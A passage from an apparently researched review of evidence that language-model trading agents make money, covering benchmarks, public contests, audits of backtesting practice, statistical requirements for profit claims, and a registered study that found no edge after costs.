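But the results don't support the word "consistently". The table shows how many of the 80 combinations of design, model and asset did better than holding the asset.

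| Asset | Return from holding | Combinations that made a profit | Combinations that beat holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 46.9% | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Bitcoin | 0.7% | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Ether | 18.6% | 13 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

In total, 35 combinations made a profit and 23 beat holding. Most of the successes came from BioMarin, where an agent that did nothing for two months would also have beaten holding.

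One design, HedgeFundAgent, had the same results to the second decimal with all five language models. It made 39.7% on ether and 23.7% on BioMarin but lost 29.2% on Tesla and 9.1% on bitcoin. Qian, Peng and colleagues say its structure, in which sixteen specialised agents report to two managers, makes it robust to the choice of model. But identical results suggest that the choice of model had no effect on its trades. Its five results for each asset should therefore count as one, which leaves 64 results, 15 of which beat holding the asset.

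The best Sharpe ratio was 6.47, from a single-agent design called InvestorAgent that traded Tesla using GPT-4.1. Holding Tesla over the same two months gave a ratio of 6.00 and a higher return, 46.9% against 40.8%. InvestorAgent had smaller swings, which investors may reasonably value, but the 0.47 difference in Sharpe ratio is small when each ratio has a standard error of about 2.4. InvestorAgent's result was also the best of 20 attempts on Tesla.

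The scoring is also a problem because "hold" is supposed to keep the current position but earns nothing, as if the agent had no position. Each day, the agent's return is the price change multiplied by 1 if it answers "buy", −1 if it answers "sell" and 0 if it answers "hold". An agent that bought Tesla on the first day and answered "hold" from then on would miss nearly all of the rise. The formula also leaves out trading costs, and the portfolios are simulated, although the prices are live.

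To show that the agents understood the market, the paper describes three dates on which one of them bet against bitcoin. Two bets worked and one failed. Coin flips would get at least two out of three right half the time, and the dates came from a two-month record.

The finding that an agent's design matters more than its language model is plausible but uncertain. The study reports only one run of each combination, so ordinary variation between runs could look like an effect of the design or the model. HedgeFundAgent's identical results across language models also make the choice of model seem less important than it may be for the other three designs.

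*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 language models over 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. The models divided simulated money among 15 large American stocks and cash, and separately among ten contracts on the prediction market Polymarket. All the models used the same agent design.

All 21 models made money on stocks, with returns from 1.8% to 6.3%. Because they all succeeded at once, a rising market is the most likely explanation, but the main results include no index fund to check this against. The Sharpe ratios also suggest this. Over 50 days, luck alone would give the Sharpe ratios of independent, equally skilled accounts a standard deviation of about 2.2. The actual standard deviation was only 0.6, presumably because the models held much the same stocks, so their accounts rose and fell together. The highest ratio, 2.64 for GPT-4.1, was little more than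 one standard error above zero.

On Polymarket only four models made money, and the average loss was 22%. GPT-4.1, which had made the most on stocks, lost 33.7%. Across all the models, Sharpe ratios on stocks and on Polymarket had almost no correlation. Luck would produce this pattern, but so would skills that are useful in only one of the markets. Either way, a good result on stocks can't be taken as a sign of general trading ability.

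The models' scores on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, did not predict profits either. Their rank correlation was 0.05 with returns on stocks and −0.38 with returns on Polymarket. With 21 models, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.38 occurs by chance about one time in eleven. Among these 2025 models, the ones people preferred weren't noticeably better at trading, though 50 days is too short to rule out a modest advantage.

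Yu and colleagues also tested whether the agents were guessing at random, by replacing each day's portfolio with the one the agent had held several days earlier. If an agent responds usefully to new information, its old decisions should earn less. The delayed agent holds a similar mix of assets, so the comparison removes much of the market's influence. Longer delays generally lowered returns in both markets, by about 2% on Polymarket. The exception was a two-day delay on stocks, which raised returns by 0.03%.

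The paper concludes that the agents do not act randomly, which is probably right, since their explanations often cite news and recent prices. But an agent can respond to news systematically and still lose money, as most of these agents did on Polymarket.

Results across public contests are similar. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them, according to the Bloomberg report published by ThinkAdvisor. Every contest had at least one profitable model, so someone looking for a success story could have found one in any of them, but the median model made money in only two.

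Public contests might also miss the best agents. The models entered usually lack the private data and fast execution of a large hedge fund, and a firm whose agent had a real advantage would have good reason to keep it secret. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while".

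## What evidence such a claim needs before it is accepted

Traders tend to compete away easy profits, as they would if a real stock always reversed direction at $90. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026), an audit of 91 papers on trading with language models, cites earlier research showing that patterns in returns weaken once people know about them. People with working strategies therefore have a reason to keep them secret, so announced strategies are probably worse on average than secret ones.

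Nobody knows what share of announced strategies work, but suppose it is 1 in 100. Out of 1,000 strategies, 10 work and 990 don't. A test with 80% power passes 8 of the 10. If it also passes 5% of the worthless strategies, or about 50, a strategy that passes has only a 14% chance of working. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about one worthless strategy passes, and the chance rises to 89%. The chance also depends heavily on the starting share. If 1 in 10 strategies worked, it would be 64% even with the 5% false-positive rate.

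The stricter test needs about two and a half times as much data to have the same power. For a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, a one-sided test for a positive result needs about 15 years of data instead of 6.

These figures assume that worthless strategies pass only by luck. If 5% of them profit from an undetected leak of future information, those strategies will also pass the stricter test, and the 89% falls back to 14%. Most of what follows is therefore about how researchers set up and record a test.

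### An experiment on the missing goal

A controlled comparison could show where an agent's tendency to make money comes from. The experiment proposed below does not come from the literature.

The test compares three agents that share the same simulator, horizon and permitted trades. One maximises the path entropy of its possible futures, one maximises its expected balance, and one trades at random. Each trades in a range-traded market, a null market and a backtest on held-out real prices. The range-traded market needs random shocks, because path entropy exerts no force when there is only one possible future. In the simulated markets, the two planning agents know the rule that generates the price. For real prices, they share a model fitted to earlier data.

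The option-keeping agent comes in three versions. The first records its balance in dollars, and the second records the logarithm of its balance. The third records only the stock's price and the percentage of the account invested in it, so its state doesn't include its wealth. The state also has to leave out the number of shares, because wealth could be calculated from it. No version should have a bankruptcy rule, which would give even the logarithmic agent a reason to avoid losses.

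| Explanation of the profit | Range-traded market | Null market | Held-out real prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money gives the agent real options | Profit with dollars or logarithms, but not without wealth | No average profit | Profit only if the fitted model predicts prices |
| Recording dollars supplies the goal | Profit with dollars only | No average profit | The same, with dollars only |
| The market rewards almost any trading | The random agent does about as well | No average profit | No advantage over the random agent |
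| The simulator leaks future prices | Profit beyond what the price rule allows | Average profit | Profit that disappears in live trading |
| The agent has skill in real markets | Profit | No average profit | Profit after costs, well above the random agent |

The random agent is necessary because trading at random can be profitable when a stock's price moves up and down within a range. Suppose the price swings between $90 and $110, and the agent invests a new random percentage of its money each time the price reverses, averaging 50%. Its expected balance grows by about 1% per cycle, because the stock gains 22% on the way up and loses only 18% on the way down. An agent that has learned to buy low and sell high should do far better.

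The researchers could also use the null market to distinguish option-keeping from profit-seeking by an agent's positions alone, although neither should make money there. If trading costs money, an agent that maximises its expected balance should stay in cash. An agent that maximises path entropy and records its wealth should still make large bets, because they make its future more varied.

If the option-keeping agent makes money when the unit is dollars but not when it is logarithms, as the earlier calculation predicts, the designers gave it the preference for money by choosing the unit. If it makes money with both, Wissner-Gross would have much better evidence that a desire for wealth follows from keeping options open. Many simulated runs can keep chance from obscuring the answer. For example, if returns in the null market have a standard deviation of 20% between runs, 10,000 runs would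 measure their average with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points.

### Requirements for a claim of profit

Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2019) proposed rules for this kind of research in *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*, before language models began to trade. According to a summary by the research site CXO Advisory, their protocol has seven elements, including starting from a reasonable hypothesis and keeping track of everything tried. They also warn, according to the summary, that about 55 years of good stock data (roughly 660 monthly returns) is a tiny sample for most machine learning.

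A claim that an AI trades profitably should come with published code and a stated objective. Otherwise nobody can check what the designers told the program to do, or whether the backtest gave it future prices. *Beyond Agent Architecture* (Yao and Zheng, 2026) audited 30 studies of trading with language models and found at least some of the code, prompts, data or similar material for 18 of them.

Registering a plan before the test stops researchers from changing what they test after seeing the results. The plan should name the strategy, the period, the measure of success and the comparison. Researchers often freeze a plan with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. But *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that hashes kept by its own authors can't prove that the plan came before the data. Someone independent should therefore receive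 the plan and date it.

The claim needs a log of every trial, because without one a lucky result can look like the only attempt. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how to count the trials. Four prompts combined with three memory settings make 12 versions of an agent, and running each version five times makes 60 runs. A researcher has chosen from 12 candidates if they keep the version with the best average, or from 60 if they keep the best single run. The paper also notes that FinMem's developers chose its risk setting based on its return during the test itself.

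Many published trial counts don't show how many strategies the researchers tried. Of the 75 papers with a trading test in Zhang's audit, 23 gave a count of trials without correcting for it. Thirteen of those counts were repeated runs of one version, which show only how much that version's results vary. The choice of count can change a result considerably. In *Track or Follow?* (2026), a registered trading study, the deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.66 over the two main candidates and 0.41 over all 73 registered trials.

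A language model also needs to be tested on data from after its training cutoff, because its results on earlier data may reflect memorization rather than forecasting. Only 24 of the 75 papers clearly had such a test period. Of the other 51, only one had any control for what might have been in the model's training data.

The test should deduct realistic trading costs, because a strategy that profits when trades are free may lose money once they are paid for. Zhang found that 51% of the trading tests deducted no costs. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found explicit costs in 47 of 80 studies. Yao and Zheng could identify some treatment of costs or turnover in 14 of their 30 studies, but found no complete treatment in any of them. Across the three audits, around half of the studies appear to leave costs out, though the samples overlap and the definitions differ.

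Yao and Zheng illustrate the effect with a fixed rule that imitates a cautious language model. The rule traded ten large American stocks over about 18 months ending in June 2024.

| Cost per dollar traded | Return of the rule | Return from holding the stocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 147% | 120% |
| 0.10% | 131% | 120% |
| 0.25% | 108% | 120% |

The rule's advantage disappears at a cost of roughly 0.17%. Zhang recommends that every study report its break-even cost, which lets readers with higher costs see whether the result still holds for them.

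Running the agent with several random seeds shows whether its profit depended on one lucky run, though Xu and colleagues stress that reruns don't create new market histories. Reporting exposures keeps readers from mistaking gains from a rising market for skill. Wang recommends reporting alpha and exposure with every return, and comparing each agent with an index fund, an equal-weight portfolio and a trend-following rule.

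Yao and Zheng's nine-item checklist covers the choice of stocks, data sources, leakage, test dates, the timing of trades, costs, model versions, seeds and the release of code. It is good for making a study reproducible, but it omits how many strategies the researchers tried and how much of the return came from the market. Researchers could complete it and still report the luckiest of 1,000 strategies in a rising market.

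Running the strategy in a second backtesting engine, the software that simulates the trades, can reveal errors in the first. In *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026), Yin, Miki and colleagues ran 15 strategies through five engines on American stocks from 2020 to 2024. With no trading costs, the engines agreed exactly. With costs, they differed by less than 0.75 percentage points of total return for 12 strategies, but by up to 3.71 points for strategies that traded heavily. The differences never turned a positive Sharpe ratio negative.

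They also found seven defects in three engines, some much more serious than these differences. One was a default setting in the popular library Backtrader that divides the user's commission rate by 100. Suppose a strategy trades an amount equal to its whole account once a day at a commission of 0.1%. It should lose about 22% of its money to commissions over a year, but with this defect the backtest would show a loss of only 0.25%. Running the strategy on a second engine would probably expose this mistake, but not a wrong date in the news data, because both engines would use the same data.

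Independent replication catches errors that one research group repeats in all its work. It also helps when few strategies are real. In the example with 1 real strategy in 100, a strategy that passes one ordinary 5% test has a 14% chance of being real, and one that passes two such tests on separate data has a 72% chance. Repeating the same backtest on the same prices checks the code but does not count as a second test.

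An audited record of trading with real money guards against simulated prices that no one would have offered and against mistakes in the agent's own report of its trades. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks records from brokers, exchanges and public blockchains above an agent's logs and explanations. In the paper's fictional example, the agent's count is 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800.

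A real-money record can include many accounts but cover only a short period. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded real cryptocurrency with their users' money. They all traded in the same small market for the same 21 days, so the number of accounts is little evidence of how they would do in another month.

Few studies come close to meeting all these requirements. In Zhang's audit, only five of the 75 papers with a trading test deducted costs, controlled for leakage and reported the number of trials. Zhang sells research tools in this area and used language models to classify the papers, but he released the classifications with supporting quotations, so others can check them.

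### A registered study with a trial log

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a careful test of whether AI models that read company news can predict the returns of S&P 500 stocks. The researchers wrote their plan on 24 October 2026 and froze it with a hash four days later. Software kept the prices for January to July 2026 locked until the plan was frozen, and recorded every access. The researchers also logged every version they evaluated, which came to 545 trials by the time they tested the trading strategies.

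The researchers trained their own model on news and returns up to June 2025, then checked it on the next two quarters. The results looked promising, with an average daily rank correlation between its forecasts and the stocks' moves of 0.055 in the first quarter and 0.065 in the second. On the locked data, the correlation fell to 0.020, only 1.7 standard errors above zero.

None of the registered strategies held up after trading costs and the correction for the number of trials. The strategy with the best Sharpe ratio before costs, 1.88, broke even at a cost of 0.083% per trade and had a ratio of −0.38 at 0.10%. Another strategy had a ratio of 1.50 after costs, but it held one stock long and one short on only a handful of days. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.024, the highest in the test.

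The commercial models' forecasts matched how prices moved overnight but not how they moved after the market opened. By the time a trader could act at the open, the price already reflected the news. Wang's tests of headlines published after the close had suggested the same.

After unlocking the data, Dehkordi and colleagues also looked for conditions in which the forecasts worked better, such as certain types of news. They examined 75 combinations of model and condition. Eight had worked in both of the earlier quarters, but five of those reversed direction on the 2026 data. Trading versions of these combinations had reached Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 in the earlier data, but all of them lost money after costs in 2026, so success in two consecutive quarters was not enough evidence that they would keep working.

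The study has weaknesses. The models came out in September and October 2026, so their training data may have covered the test period. The researchers hid the companies' names, but commercial models still picked the right company out of four in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with 28% for a guess based only on how much news each company had. Memorized information should have improved the forecasts, which makes the negative result more convincing but would have made a positive one hard to trust. The main results also come from a single training run of the team's own model, and the news data is private, so replication would be difficult. The team has registered another test on news from after the models' release but has not yet run it.

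### Whether one score could replace the list

A single grade would be easier to use than ten requirements. Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026) describe one, the MinervaScore, in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*. Their company's trading platform uses it to grade strategies from 0 to 100. It combines five tests: the deflated Sharpe ratio, the probability of backtest overfitting, a comparison with a benchmark that allows for repeated testing, a minimum length of record, and a check that the profits don't all come from one type of market. A strategy must pass all five to score 80 or more.

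In simulated markets, where the researchers knew which strategies had a real advantage, the score ranked such a strategy above a lucky one 98.9% of the time. But the deflated Sharpe ratio did almost as well on its own, at 98.8%. In a registered test on unseen real data, the score had a rank correlation of only 0.013 with later results, which chance could easily produce.

Santoni and colleagues report that few strategies in that test had any advantage left, so there may have been little for the score to detect. They don't present the score as a prediction of profit. It could still help reject weak backtests, but a strategy that used the next day's prices in its backtest would probably score very well.

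### The 2013 demonstration against the list

| Requirement | What is public about the 2013 trading demonstration |
|---|---|
| Code and stated objective | The general formula, but no trading code and no description of the account's variables |
| Registered plan | None known |
| Log of all trials | None known |
| Data from after training | No real data; the program may have had the rule that generated the price |
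| Realistic costs | Not mentioned |
| Several seeds | One run shown |
| Exposures | Not reported |
| Second engine | None known |
| Independent replication | Rebuilt programs for other tasks, none for trading |
| Audited real-money record | None; the money was simulated |

The demonstration meets only part of the first requirement. A missing exposure figure matters less here than it would for a real stock, because holding a range-traded stock earns nothing over a full cycle. A rising market therefore could not explain growth that lasted for many cycles.

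The illustration lasted twelve seconds and its narrator called the stock simulated, so it would be unfair to require brokerage records. The narrower claim, that a program that keeps its options open can trade such a stock profitably, needs only the code, the variables, the trading costs and enough runs for others to repeat. If the original program still exists, Wissner-Gross could probably supply these easily. Most people would take the broader claim, that Entropica could "earn money trading stocks", to mean real stocks, and there is no public evidence from real prices for that.

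### Claims that can and cannot be tested quickly

These requirements could rule out nearly every strategy, including good ones, but how serious that is depends on how many independent bets a strategy makes. Suppose a strategy wins 51% of its bets and gains or loses the same amount each time. Showing that it wins more than half its bets, with 80% power and a 0.1% false-positive rate, takes about 38,600 bets. That is 39 trading days at 1,000 independent bets a day, but 153 years at one a day. Gencay makes the same point about high-frequency trading firms, which can gather enough evidence in months.

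The bets must be independent. If each pair among 100 stocks has a correlation of 0.3, holding all of them gives about as much evidence as three independent bets. If the trader hedges out the market's movements and the correlation falls to 0.02, the stocks count as about 34 independent bets.

Claims of very high performance can also be tested quickly. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 4 could pass the stricter test in about a year, while one with a true ratio of 0.5 would need about 62 years. If a strategy is said to have a ratio of 4 but does much worse, its results will soon show the shortfall.

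Some good strategies that trade slowly will therefore remain unproven. Gencay tested a well-documented rule that buys assets whose prices have been rising. It made 55% over nine years of held-out data, but the confidence interval for its Sharpe ratio included zero. An investor might reasonably put some money into such a rule, given the evidence for it from other markets and periods. A new strategy from an AI lacks that evidence, so a similar result would be much less persuasive.

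A firm that wants to keep its code secret could still let outsiders check its profits. It could publish a hash of each day's orders before the market opens and reveal the orders a month later, while a broker confirms the trades. This would not show whether the program had a goal. The firm would also have to register every account in advance, since it could otherwise run 100 accounts secretly and reveal only the best one.
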